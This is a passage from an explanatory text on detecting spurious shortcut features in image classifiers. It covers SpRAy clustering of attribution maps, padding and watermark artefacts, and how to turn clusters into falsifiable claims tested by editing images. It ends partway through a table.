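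The researchers added that part when they prepared the photographs for the network, which accepts only square images. They shrank each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels, filled the missing rows or columns by repeating the border pixels, and cut out the central 227 × 227 pixels. A 4:3 landscape photograph, for example, shrinks to 256 × 192 pixels and needs 32 extra rows at the top and 32 at the bottom. After the cut, about 17 rows of padding remain at the top and 17 at the bottom, together roughly 15% of the final image. If the border of the photograph is clear sky, the padding is a smooth blue band.

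Nobody could have found this feature by looking through the dataset, since the researchers' own preparation of the images had created it. They suspected that the network had learned to associate smooth bands at the edges with aeroplanes, and tested this by making the images square in other ways:

- **Mirroring** fills the gap with a reflection of the photograph, which may include clouds or other structure.
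- **Cropping** cuts the largest possible square from the middle, so no padding is necessary.
- **Sky-blue padding** fills the gap with a blue taken from one of the test images.
- **Random colour** fills the gap with one colour chosen at random for each image.
- **Random noise** gives every pixel in the gap a random value.

On the aeroplane photographs, each of these lowered the average aeroplane score compared with repeating the border pixels. Noise lowered it most, followed by a random colour, and sky blue lowered it much less than either. In two examples the researchers show, sky-blue padding slightly raised the score, although it did not match the sky in the photographs.

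The drop with noise is weak evidence by itself, since the network had probably never seen such borders and they might disrupt its output for any class. Cropping also makes the aeroplane larger and removes part of the scene. Comparing sky blue with a random colour is more informative because both produce smooth bands and only the colour differs. The results suggest that the network responds to both smoothness and plausible sky colours.

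Lapuschkin and colleagues then repeated the test on all the photographs not labelled "aeroplane". Smooth padding in a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score for these images, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. General disruption cannot easily explain why adding a blue band to a picture of something else would raise its aeroplane score. The researchers also separated about 3,800 landscape photographs, which need padding at the top and bottom, from about 900 portrait photographs, which need it at the sides. Smooth padding raised the score more at the top and bottom than at the sides, as expected from the maps.

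The evidence for reliance is therefore better here than for the caption, because it comes from whole sets of images and several kinds of change. But the effect is only partial. The researchers compared relevance inside and outside the box around each aeroplane and found that the network depended little on the surroundings for this class. They conclude that it detects aeroplanes "in part" by the bands. They warn that it might give many false alarms if someone pointed a camera at the sky, but they did not test this.

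### Ranking a thousand classes

With 20 classes, a person can look at every eigenvalue plot, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images each. In *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (2019), Anders, Marinč and colleagues therefore looked for a score for choosing which classes to inspect first. This preprint was the first version of *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, which appeared in a journal in 2022.

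They computed attribution maps for VGG-16, a neural network from 2014, and clustered each class separately. They scored each class using Fisher discriminant analysis, which finds the direction in which the clusters are furthest apart relative to their width. This method is unrelated to the Fisher-vector classifier, despite the similar name.

Each map is a point $x_i$ in the spectral embedding. If $\mu_k$ is the average of the points in cluster $C_k$ and $\mu$ is the average of all points, two matrices describe the spread within the *K* clusters and the spread between them:

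$$S_w = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x_i \in C_k}(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top \qquad S_b = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

The general formula allows several directions at once. Anders and colleagues found that the best single direction was enough for ranking classes. In that case, the separability of a clustering is the largest value that this ratio takes for any direction *v*:

$$J(v) = \frac{v^\top S_b\, v}{v^\top S_w\, v}$$

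Suppose a class has four maps, embedded in one dimension at 0, 2, 8 and 10. K-means with two clusters groups them as {0, 2} and {8, 10}. The cluster averages are 1 and 9, and the overall average is 5. The spread between clusters is 4² + 4² = 32, the spread within them is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the ratio is 8. If the points were at 0, 4, 6 and 10, the clusters would be {0, 4} and {6, 10}, and the ratio would be only 18/16, or about 1.1.

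The ratio depends on the number of clusters, which nobody knows in advance. Anders and colleagues ran k-means with every number from 2 to 30 and averaged the 29 results:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{29}\sum_{K=2}^{30}\max_v J_K(v)$$

Even a class without real groups gets a score above zero, because k-means divides its points anyway. The score is therefore useful for comparing classes, but no value proves that a class has separate strategies. The formula for $S_b$ counts each cluster once, however many images it contains. This helps in a search for spurious features, since a small group of nearly identical maps can add as much to the score as a large one.

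| Highest scores | τ | Lowest scores | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 4.77 | Sliding door | 0.41 |
| Stethoscope | 1.28 | Bannister | 0.42 |
| Book jacket | 1.14 | Pencil sharpener | 0.43 |
| Bottle cap | 1.13 | Thresher | 0.43 |
| Tennis ball | 1.13 | Wallet | 0.43 |
| Clumber (a spaniel) | 1.12 | Home theatre | 0.44 |
| Stole (a shawl) | 1.06 | Fountain | 0.44 |

The laptop class has by far the highest score because it contains computer-generated pictures that show a laptop in the same pose, down to the pixel, which makes their maps almost identical. The scores from second place down are much closer together, so their exact order probably means little. Some high scores may also have a harmless cause. Tennis balls, for instance, all look much alike.

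### What the ImageNet clusters contained

Anders and colleagues then looked for what the images within a cluster had in common. In the stole class, one group of photographs had digitally rounded corners and apparently came from a single photographer. Another group showed the stole on a wooden mannequin with a plain block for a head. Many garbage truck pictures had a yellow watermark in the lower left corner. Some stethoscope pictures had bands at the top and bottom, which this time were part of the original files. The jigsaw puzzle class contained ordinary pictures overlaid with a digital pattern of puzzle pieces, in at least three versions. A series of mountain bike pictures had nearly identical grey borders. The researchers also mention two watermarks on pictures of cartons, one of faint Chinese characters across the middle and a small orange one at the lower right.

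Most of these features stay in one place, and the researchers compared maps by Euclidean distance, which favours such features. They had also tried the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which describes each map by the distances between its own bright points, so two maps with the same pattern are close together even if the pattern has moved or turned. It grouped great grey owls by the shape of the face and head, and ring-necked snakes by the head and the bright band behind it. But the researchers found it hard to derive clear hypotheses from these groups and went back to Euclidean distance, where the shared feature was usually visible at a glance.

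In the later version of the work, Anders and colleagues also clustered relevance from the inner layers of VGG-16. Separability was highest at the input for classes with simple artefacts in fixed positions, but in a deeper layer for the swimming trunks class, where the model responded to bare upper bodies. An investigator who clusters only pixel maps may therefore miss features like bare upper bodies. Someone still has to decide whether a cluster is a fault, which can be difficult, as with a bare chest in a picture of swimming trunks.

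### Adding and removing the ImageNet artefacts

Anders and colleagues tested a selection of these features by adding them to some images and removing them from others. They added most of them to 2,000 randomly chosen images from other classes, but added the mannequin head to only 10 because it needed careful placing. To remove a feature, they digitally filled in the area it covered in validation images. The table gives the average change in the probability of the artefact's own class, in percentage points.

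| Class and artefact | After adding it to other classes | After removing it | Images in the removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stole, rounded corners | +0.04 | −17.6 | 10 |
| Stole, mannequin head | +0.8 | −37.1 | 13 |
| Jigsaw puzzle, pattern 1 | +1.6 | −1.5 | 44 |
| Jigsaw puzzle, pattern 2 | +84.2 | −91.6 | 44 |
| Jigsaw puzzle, pattern 3 | +95.4 | −93.1 | 44 |
| Mountain bike, grey border | +0.01 | +2.1 | 17 |

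The second and third jigsaw patterns have huge effects both when added and when removed. Adding either to almost any picture is enough for VGG-16 to call it a jigsaw puzzle. Relying on these patterns is not clearly a mistake. The researchers note that in many pictures labelled as jigsaw puzzles, the pattern is the only thing that fits the label, so a sensible classifier would also stop predicting a puzzle once the pattern was removed. It is more worrying that the network seems to have memorised particular patterns. Testing it on an ordinary photograph of a puzzle on a table would show whether it recognises puzzles in general.

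Removing the mannequin head from pictures of stoles lowers the probability of "stole" by 37 points, but adding one to other pictures barely changes it. The network appears to use the head as supporting evidence when there is also a stole. Anders and colleagues describe the class as having backup strategies, because "stole" fell by less than one place in the ranking of labels when they removed either artefact. They also count the additions as confirmation, since adding the rounded corners moved "stole" up by 58 places on average and adding the mannequin head moved it up by 106. But moving from 500th to 442nd place among 1,000 labels does not change the network's answer. The probabilities are a better guide, and they support reliance on the artefacts only in pictures of stoles. Those results come from 10 and 13 images.

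Neither test supported the hypothesis that VGG-16 relies on the grey border to recognise mountain bikes. Adding the border moved "mountain bike" down by 101 places on average, and removing it made almost no difference. Yet the maps with relevance on the border had formed a clearly separate cluster. The researchers think this may be because other classes, such as espresso makers and guillotines, also contain pictures with similar borders. They also show a moped that VGG-16 labels as a mountain bike once it has the border. That picture alone would seem to confirm the hypothesis, but the average over 2,000 images contradicts it.

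The garbage truck watermark is a borderline case. Anders and colleagues trained VGG-16 further on garbage trucks and four other classes. When they then added the watermark to every validation image, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 96.4%. In the later version, they repeated the test with 100 classes and were surprised that the watermark had so little effect. The Chinese characters on cartons mattered more, since a model retrained to ignore them did clearly better on images containing them than a model retrained in the ordinary way.

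The researchers also found some of the artefacts in ImageNet's validation images, so the usual test on those images would not expose a model's reliance on them. Attribution maps for two other networks, VGG-19, which is slightly deeper than VGG-16, and DenseNet-121, which has a different design, also assigned relevance to the carton, garbage truck, jigsaw and stole artefacts. This evidence comes only from maps, and the mountain bike border is a reason to test it by editing images as well.

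### Coloured plasters in skin images

The later version of the work also covers skin lesions. Anders and colleagues trained VGG-16 on ISIC 2019, a collection of close-up photographs for diagnosing skin cancer and other conditions, and it reached 82.15% accuracy on held-out images. Some of the photographs show a colourful plaster beside the lesion, but only in the largest class, melanocytic nevus, a benign mole. A model that treats a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer with a plaster beside it.

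The researchers present the plasters as a known problem of the collection, so this is another feature that people knew about beforehand. To test it, they compared the network's inner activations for mole images with and without plasters, computed a direction in activation space that separated the two groups, and added this direction to the activations of every image. They did not paste plasters into photographs, because plasters vary in colour, shape and position, and no single cut-out would represent them all.

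At the tenth layer of the network's feature extractor, this reduced the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11. The average probability of "melanocytic nevus" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. At the input layer, the same procedure lowered both, which suggests that it only disrupted the network there.

The result shows that the network uses whatever the direction represents, which may include more than the plaster. If mole photographs with plasters also tend to have a certain lighting, the direction could represent that too. Anders and colleagues checked this by computing maps for the direction itself. At layer 10, the relevance was concentrated on the plasters, but at layer 4 it was more diffuse and fell partly on the mole. The evidence for plasters is therefore fairly good at the deeper layer, although it is less direct than an edited photograph would be.

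### Newer models

These models are all old. Neural networks have since replaced the family of methods that includes the Fisher-vector classifier, VGG-16 is from 2014, and DenseNet-121 is from 2017. Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide the image into square patches and combine information across all of them. The PASCAL and ImageNet results do not show whether the maps of such models form equally clear clusters.

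Researchers still use the procedure, particularly in medicine. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans. It reduces the scans and their LRP maps to a resolution of 2 mm, clusters them, and computes an average map for each group. Before the scans are classified, skull-stripping software removes everything but the brain from them. As with the aeroplanes, the shortcut in the title comes from how the images were prepared.

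*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) presents a method for finding and correcting faults in medical models. The method includes clustering both pixel maps and relevance from inner layers, but a person still judges the unusual clusters. In 2026, Delzer and Bender ran SpRAy on a much simpler dataset of handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white, so they knew in advance which feature the clusters should reveal.

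Research on vision transformers has produced other ways of finding spurious features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) breaks the network's computation for one image down into a graph of simpler features. In one example, the last layer's feature for "freight car" drew on earlier features for containers and graffiti. The researchers could then switch off the graffiti feature inside the network and see whether the model depended on it less. This method shows in more detail how the model reaches its answer, but someone first has to choose an image that contains the spurious feature.

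## Turning a cluster into a claim that could be false

If every image in a cluster has a caption where the attribution maps are bright, the model may rely on the caption, but other explanations usually fit the same maps. The investigator therefore has to state the caption hypothesis precisely enough for a test to contradict it, and work out how it differs from the alternatives.

### Why a cluster does not name a feature

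Several features can share one place. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to tell smiling from unsmiling faces in photographs that all had a watermark at the bottom right, usually bolder on the smiling faces. The maps are bright on the watermark. Its boldness helps separate the two classes, but its presence can't, because every photograph has it. A viewer might still guess from the maps that the classifier responds to the watermark's presence.

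The older Fisher-vector classifier's aeroplane maps are similarly bright in the upper part of the picture, where there is usually sky, so the feature could be blueness, brightness or smoothness. The classifier converts every photograph to grey before computing anything else, so it cannot respond to blueness itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that it had learned to recognise a uniform background, because a tree or even part of the aeroplane counted as evidence against "aeroplane" when it interrupted the sky.

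Clusters also do not match features one to one. The caption on the horse photographs produced two clusters, one for portrait and one for landscape images. Conversely, if two photo agencies print different logos in the same corner, both logos fill the same cells of the 20 × 20 grid, so their maps may end up in a single cluster.

Features that tend to occur together are also hard to separate. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that both of their classifiers recognised a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles. Either the hurdles or the horses' shape could explain this, because many of these photographs show a horse from the front in mid-jump, which makes it look unusually tall and narrow. The neural network found every horse in the group with the tallest and narrowest outlines, and its maps were bright on the horses and the riders' knees, not on the hurdles.

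Some features have no distinct region. A yellowish colour cast changes every pixel slightly, and a background texture may cover most of the picture. The relevance for such a feature could be spread thinly over the whole map, or fall mainly on the horse if the cast matters most there. In the second case, the map would look just like one from a model that recognises horses properly. Delzer and Bender note that the importance of two such features is especially hard to judge when they cover the same pixels.

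Finally, a cluster may come from the calculation rather than the model. Resizing split the caption cluster in two. The attribution method can also create differences. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes earlier work showing that many attribution methods produce different maps for two networks that have different weights but identical outputs for every image in a dataset. An investigator who clustered these maps could find different "strategies" in two models that behave identically.

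### Do the maps depend on the model?

The opposite problem is a method that produces much the same map whatever the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several attribution methods for this. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, working back from the output layer, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Since the shuffled labels were unrelated to the images, maps for this network should differ from those for a network trained on the real labels.

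Simple gradient maps and GradCAM passed the weight-randomization test, but guided backpropagation failed. This version of the gradient method discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using a classifier. Such maps can look convincing because people also pay attention to outlines.

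The result for maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel value was less clear. Suppose an image has four pixels with the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. In the trained network, the gradients at the last two pixels are 3 and 1, so the map is (0, 0, 3, 1). With random weights, the gradients there are −2 and 1, so the map is (0, 0, −2, 1). If we ignore the signs, both maps rank the pixels in the same order, and their rank correlation is 1. If we keep the signs, the third pixel drops from the highest score to the lowest, and the correlation is −0.33. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several parts of the network, although the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original map.

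This matters for SpRAy because, as Adebayo and colleagues mention, one version of LRP is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input in certain networks without biases. SpRAy keeps the signs when it adds up relevance in each cell, so the clustering can pick up changes that a viewer would miss. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately, for their neural network. The equivalence does not cover that rule, so the rule needs its own check.

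Later work gave these tests mixed support. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. In an ordinary photograph, the main object may be the only thing with strong outlines, so even a random network's map can highlight it. When the study used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, as did the simple gradient. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores the model.

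Researchers still use the check for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of vision transformer and finds a low rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. But a method can pass even if none of its maps shows what the model uses, because the maps only have to change when the weights do.

An investigator can apply the same idea to a whole cluster by randomising the network's weights, computing a new map for every image and repeating the clustering. If the caption cluster appears again, it probably comes from the images, the resizing or the attribution method. If it disappears, it depends on the trained weights, but the investigator still does not know which feature produces it.

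### Stronger and weaker hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers too often stop once they have a picture that makes sense to them. They compare reading such pictures to taking a Rorschach inkblot test, because viewers can find what they already expected. They also cite two studies of whether attribution maps help people predict what a model will do. The maps did not help in one study and helped only slightly in the other.

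They do not want researchers to give up intuition. An attribution method can suggest a hypothesis that other methods then test, which is how an investigator would use a cluster. But the hypothesis has to be falsifiable, which means that some possible result would show it to be wrong. Leavitt and Morcos illustrate this by improving a hypothesis about single units in a network in four stages. The same stages for the caption would look like this:

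- **Very weak:** "The caption is fundamental to how the classifier recognises horses." No experiment could contradict this, because "fundamental" has no clear meaning.
- **Weak:** "If the caption matters, some maps will be bright on it." This could turn out to be false, but such maps could also exist if the caption had little effect on the output.
- **Average:** "Removing the caption will lower the horse score." This concerns cause and effect, and it names an experiment.
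- **Strong:** "Removing the caption will lower the horse score by at least a stated amount, and by more than replacing it with other text." This also names a rival explanation and a result that would favour it.

A cluster by itself confirms only the weak version. For example, the weak version was true of the grey borders in the mountain bike pictures, but the average version was not.

Falsifiability has limits, because an investigator can always blame a failed prediction on the editing, for example by saying that some of the caption was still visible. Nobody can rule out this excuse completely, but it is less tempting if the investigator decides beforehand what a successful edit looks like and discards bad edits before seeing the model's output.

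### The form of a checkable claim

A checkable claim about a classifier can take this form: *feature F, in images of kind S, raises the score of class C by at least d, compared with a stated alternative.* If $x_F$ is an image with the feature and $x_A$ is the same image with the alternative in its place, the claim is that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in S}\left[f_C(x_F) - f_C(x_A)\right] \geq d$$

where *n* is the number of images tested and $f_C$ is the score of class *C*.

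For example, an investigator might claim that the caption raises the horse score by at least 0.5 in landscape photographs of horses, compared with the same corner filled with grass. Suppose four photographs score 0.9, 0.6, 1.1 and 0.2 with the caption, and 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 with grass. The differences are 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.65, so these results fit the claim, but the fourth photograph's score hardly changed. If the claim is about most images in a cluster, the investigator should also say what share of the scores must change by at least *d*.

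Each part of the claim matters:

- **The images (S).** The mannequin head mattered in pictures of stoles but hardly at all in other pictures. A claim about all images would be false, while one about pictures of stoles could be true.
- **The class and its score (C).** The same edit can move a label up by many places in the ranking while its probability stays close to zero. The claim should therefore say whether it concerns the rank, the probability or the score from which the network computes the probability.
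- **The size of the effect (d).** Almost any edit changes the output a little, so "the score changes" is nearly always true. If a photograph counts as a horse when its score is above zero, and the captioned horses typically score 0.5, an effect of 0.5 would be enough to change many of the answers.
- **The alternative.** If the alternative is grass, the test shows whether something about the caption matters. If it is another caption in the same style, the test shows whether these particular words matter.

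Removing the caption means filling the corner with something else, and the choice of fill determines which explanations the test can separate. This choice is easy to overlook because "without the caption" sounds like a complete description.

### Four rival claims about the caption

In the caption clusters, the Fisher-vector classifier could be responding to the text of this particular caption, any text in that corner, or any high-contrast patch there. The captioned photographs also come from one online collection, so they might share a property unrelated to the corner, such as image size or amount of compression, that the classifier responds to instead.

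The entries in the table below are illustrative predictions, not measured results. Each row shows what should happen if only the feature named there matters. "Falls" means the edit lowers the horse score by at least *d*, and "stays" means it does not.

| What the classifier responds to | Replace the words, keep the style | Replace the text with a striped patch of equal contrast | Fill the corner with grass | Keep the caption, change the size and compression |
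|---|---|---|---|---|
| This caption's text | Falls | Falls | Falls | Stays |
| Any text in that corner | Stays | Falls | Falls | Stays |
| Any high-contrast patch in that corner | Stays | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| The photo site's image format | Stays | Stays | Stays | Falls |

Changing the words tests whether the classifier relies on this caption or on text in general. The striped patch tests whether it relies on text or on contrast, and the grass tests whether it relies on any of these three or on the image format. The last edit is also necessary because, without it, we would expect no change from any edit if the classifier relied on the format, and the same if it relied on neither the format nor the corner.

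Erasing the caption from a horse photograph changed the classifier's answer, and so did pasting the caption onto a picture of a car. These edits are evidence against the image format being the main explanation, but any of the other three claims could still be true. The results support only the claim that the classifier relies on something about the caption.

The classifier's design makes some claims less likely than others. It shrinks each photograph so that its longer side is at most 480 pixels, then summarises small patches, the largest about 40 pixels wide. It does not record how the patches are arranged within an area of the image, so it probably cannot use the caption's word order, and rearranging the words should make little difference. It might still respond to the shapes of certain letters. Since the classifier summarises each quarter of the image separately as well as the whole,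 moving the caption to another corner should weaken its effect but might not remove it.

More than one claim may be partly true. If changing the words lowers the score by 0.2 and filling the corner with grass lowers it by 0.7, the particular words seem to matter somewhat, but most of the effect comes from something the old and new captions share. Measuring the size of each change is therefore more useful than recording only whether the score falls or stays the same.

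### When two claims are really different

Two claims are distinct if they predict different outputs for some feasible edit. "The classifier responds to this caption's text" and "the classifier responds to any text in the corner" are distinct because they predict different outputs when someone changes the caption's words. "The classifier responds to the caption" and "the classifier treats the caption as a sign of horses" predict the same output for every edit, so an investigator can treat them as one claim and use the clearer wording.

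Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example from translation. Spanish usually marks a person's gender, so a model translating "the doctor" from English has to choose a masculine or feminine form. Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. A unit inside the model that is active for all of them could stand for "doctor" or "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model may be choosing the gender from the profession, which would be a bias, but if it stands for "male", the model may only be passing on the stated gender.

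A sentence about a female doctor or a man who is not a doctor would help separate the two interpretations, because they predict different activity for it, whereas more sentences about male doctors would not help. Likewise, if every caption in the dataset has the same words, no example in the dataset can separate the first two claims in the table, so someone has to make one.

Whether an edit is feasible depends on the tools and the feature. It is easy to replace text in the corner of a photograph, but hard to remove a hurdle from under a jumping horse without making the picture look strange. Without a convincing edit, it may be impossible to tell for some photographs whether the model responds to the hurdle or to the jumping pose. It is then more accurate to report that the model responds to jumping scenes.

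A new rival explanation can appear after a test, as it did with the padding around the aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that adding smooth bands in a suitable colour to other pictures raised their aeroplane score. But their maps showed a strong response to the line where two evenly coloured areas met. Blue padding often creates such a line along the edge of the photograph, so the line could account for part of the effect. Blending the band gradually into the photograph would remove the line and keep the smooth colour.

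Lee and colleagues describe two more problems with claims about cause and effect inside a model. Changing one feature often alters several behaviours, and the same change may affect similar inputs differently. Both problems can also arise when an investigator edits images. Filling a corner with grass, for example, may also raise the "cow" score, or it may lower the "horse" score in portrait photographs but not in landscape ones. Measuring the scores of other classes and dividing the images into subgroups helps to reveal these effects.

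### Clustering by inner layers and concepts

Researchers have also tried to make the clusters more specific, so that fewer rival claims fit each one. One approach is to stop the backward pass of LRP at an inner layer. The network's results there are arranged in channels, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. The relevance of channel *c* is the sum over all positions *p*:

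$$r_c = \sum_p R_{c,p}$$

Each image is then a list of channel scores instead of a grid of positions. The same caption should produce similar lists whether it is in the left or right corner, so those images can join one cluster. Channel scores can also help separate features that cover the same pixels. Delzer and Bender explain that a colour cast and a background texture may use different channels in a deeper layer, in which case their images can form separate clusters.

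However, if a cluster has high relevance in channels 31 and 80, someone still has to find out what those channels respond to. Summing relevance across positions also removes information about location, so the list of channels will not show if the model responds to text only in the lower left corner. The ImageNet study also found that the best layer differs from feature to feature.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat et al., 2022) introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which helps an investigator find out what a channel responds to. The investigator chooses one or more channels and lets relevance flow back to the pixels only through them. If the lower left corner has a total relevance of 6, CRP might show that 5 passes through a channel that responds to letters and 1 through a channel that responds to grass.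 The investigator can also look at the images in which a channel has the highest relevance.

This removes some of the ambiguity about which feature in a bright region matters, but the channel's name is still a guess. The researchers describe one channel of VGG-16 as "animal on branch". When they traced the channel's relevance further back for a picture of a bird, that relevance came from channels for feathers, threads or fur together with horizontal structures. A curtain fringe on a rail might therefore activate the channel too, which would be easy to test with a few pictures.

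A channel can also have a convincing name without being necessary for the output. Leavitt and Morcos mention a unit in a language model that responded to whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers switched it off, the model could still tell positive from negative texts almost as well as before. The same might happen with a channel for captions if other channels carry the same information.

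In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer and colleagues group the images of a class by these concept relevances and choose a typical image, or prototype, for each group. The investigator can then see which combination of concepts is common in the group and how a new image differs from it. This makes it easier to notice that a group depends on, say, letters and grass together. But a prototype is still a whole photograph with many properties, and the names of its concepts are as uncertain as those of the channels they come from.

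### Clustering pieces of images

Another approach is to cut up the images and group the pieces by appearance. *IMACS* (Schoop, Wedin and colleagues, 2022) uses this to compare two models. The program divides each image into a 4 × 4 grid and picks the five tiles that seem to contribute most. It then scores each tile by blurring tiles in different combinations and measuring how the model's output changes. A separate network trained on ImageNet turns each tile's appearance into a list of numbers, and k-means groups similar tiles.

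The researchers tested this on photographs of five kinds of flowers. They trained one model on the original photographs and another on a version with a watermark at a random position in half of the sunflower pictures. One of the three clusters consisted almost entirely of watermark tiles. The second model gave these tiles high scores for "sunflower", while the first model's scores for them were mostly close to zero. Pixel maps would have spread these images across different clusters because the watermark's position varied from picture to picture.

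The comparison with the first model also makes it unlikely that the attribution method simply favours lettering. When the researchers added the watermark to half of the test images in every class, the first model was 95.1% accurate and the second was 79.6% accurate. This supports the claim that the second model relied on the watermark, although the researchers had planted the watermark and knew what to look for.

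Each tile covers a sixteenth of the image, so it can still contain several features. A watermark tile may also include some petals, and blurring the tile removes both. The separate network determines which tiles count as alike, and it may group all lettering together even if the model under study responds to only one watermark. A colour cast appears in every tile, so it may not form its own cluster.

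In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) break up the attribution maps instead of the photographs. A medium-sized network can produce about 8,000 CRP maps for a single image. The paper's method, DCNE, keeps the maps with the highest total relevance and condenses them into ten patterns that can be added together in different amounts to approximate the originals. For each pattern, it then lists the units whose CRP maps look most like it. These lists make it possible to compare maps from different photographs, so the white patch on a bird's wing can join the same cluster whether the bird faces left or right.

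The researchers tested DCNE on 300 photographs of five bird species, in which they had outlined the features that a bird guide uses to tell the species apart. DCNE's maps matched these outlines almost as well as a set of CRP maps about thirty times as large. In an ordinary map, the wing patch, the head and the tail might all be bright. DCNE can separate them, so an investigator can make a claim about the wing alone.

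But a good match with the outline of the wing patch only shows that the map is bright in the right place. DCNE compares maps by where they are bright, so units that respond to different properties of the same patch can have similar maps. The classifier might use the patch's white colour, its shape or its contrast with the darker feathers around it. Painting the patch grey would change its colour and contrast but keep its shape, while changing its outline and keeping it white would change only its shape.

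## Testing the claim by changing images

The simplest way to check a claim about a classifier is to sort existing images by whether they contain the suspected feature and compare the classifier's predictions for the two groups. This has the advantage of using only real images, but images that differ in one feature usually differ in others too. Editing only the suspected feature avoids this problem, as long as the edit doesn't unintentionally change anything else.

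### Comparing images with and without the feature

Lapuschkin and colleagues made such comparisons for the caption and the hurdles in the horse photographs. They also grouped the photographs by brightness and by the size and shape of the box around the horse. As a rough measure of pose, they used the angle between the ground and the box's diagonal, which is 45° for a square box and close to 90° for a tall, narrow one.

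The classifiers' better results on photographs with hurdles could come from the hurdles or from the jumping pose.

A hypothetical example shows how large such a misleading difference can be. Suppose a network ignores hurdles and detects 95% of jumping horses and 75% of other horses. Suppose also that 80% of the photographs with hurdles show a jump, compared with 10% of those without. The network then detects 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91% of the horses in photographs with hurdles and 77% of those in photographs without. The groups differ by 14 percentage points, although erasing the hurdles would not change which horses the network detects.

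Comparing only horses in similar poses would help if there were enough photographs of each combination. It could not help with the tallest boxes, where the neural network already found every horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at the network's attribution maps, which were not bright on the hurdles. This makes pose the better guess, but it is still a guess because nobody erased the hurdles and measured the output. The researchers also warn that comparing groups may measure the effect of a correlated feature instead of the intended one.

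### Removing and inserting a feature

In an intervention test, the investigator changes the feature and compares the classifier's output before and after. They can remove the feature, insert it into images of other classes, replace it with something similar, or use a generative model to redraw the image with the feature altered.

Removing a feature from images that have it shows whether the classifier's answer depends on it, and inserting the feature into images that lack it shows whether it is enough to change the answer. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. The table gives the expected results for four simple rules that a horse classifier might follow.

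| The classifier answers "horse" if it detects | Erase the caption from a captioned horse photograph | Paste the caption onto a photograph of a car |
|---|---|---|
| A horse | Still "horse" | Still not "horse" |
| The caption | No longer "horse" | Becomes "horse" |
| Either one | Still "horse" | Becomes "horse" |
| Both together | No longer "horse" | Still not "horse" |

If an investigator only erases captions, a classifier that accepts either the horse or the caption gives the same results as one that ignores captions, even though it would also label a captioned car as a horse. If the investigator only pastes captions onto cars, a classifier that requires both the horse and the caption gives the same results as one that ignores captions, even though it would miss every horse without a caption. The two tests together distinguish all four rules.

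Real classifiers add up graded evidence, so the results are rarely as clear-cut as those in the table. The result for the mannequin head in the stole photographs was close to the last row, because removing the head had a large effect and inserting it into other pictures had almost none.

### Two measures of the effect

Investigators usually report the mean change in the class score or the share of images for which the classifier's answer changes. It is best to report both. The share depends on how close the images were to the threshold before the edit. If the threshold is 0.5 and an edit raises the probability of "malignant" by 0.32 in three images that started at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, only the third image's answer changes. The mean can be close to zero if an edit raises the score in half of the images and lowers it in the other half.

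Probabilities can also hide a large effect when the classifier is very confident. Under the usual logistic formula for two classes, a score of 10 corresponds to a probability of 99.995%. If the caption contributes 4 of those 10 points, removing it lowers the score by 40% but lowers the probability only to 99.75%, a drop of about a quarter of a percentage point. The score from which the network computes the probability is therefore worth recording too.

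### Black frames on skin lesions

In *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) carried out every step from clustering to an insertion test on a network that classifies close-up photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Bissoto and colleagues had already given reason to suspect such networks. They covered every lesion in a widely used collection with a black shape and trained a network on what was left. It gave a random malignant case a higher score than a random benign one more than 73% of the time (an AUC above 73%), only about ten points worse than with the lesions visible. The result was almost the same when plain black boxes hid even the lesions' outlines. Something in the surrounding skin or the photography evidently indicated the diagnosis, but the experiment could not identify it.

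Mikołajczyk and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 that reached an AUC of 0.869 and computed attribution maps for it. They argue that SpRAy groups maps by where they are bright and ignores what the image shows there. An unusual structure at the bottom of a lesion and a ruler at the bottom of the photograph could therefore end up in the same cluster. To avoid this, they reduced each map to 20 numbers and each image to 10, then clustered the maps and images together. They did the reduction with Isomap, an algorithm that tries to preserve distances measured from neighbour to neighbour through the data. They called the method Global Explanations for Bias Identification (GEBI).

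They compared it with four other versions, always asking for four clusters:

| Clustered items | How they were shortened | Resulting clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps, as in SpRAy | Resizing | Two main clusters, and two with 14 and 4 images |
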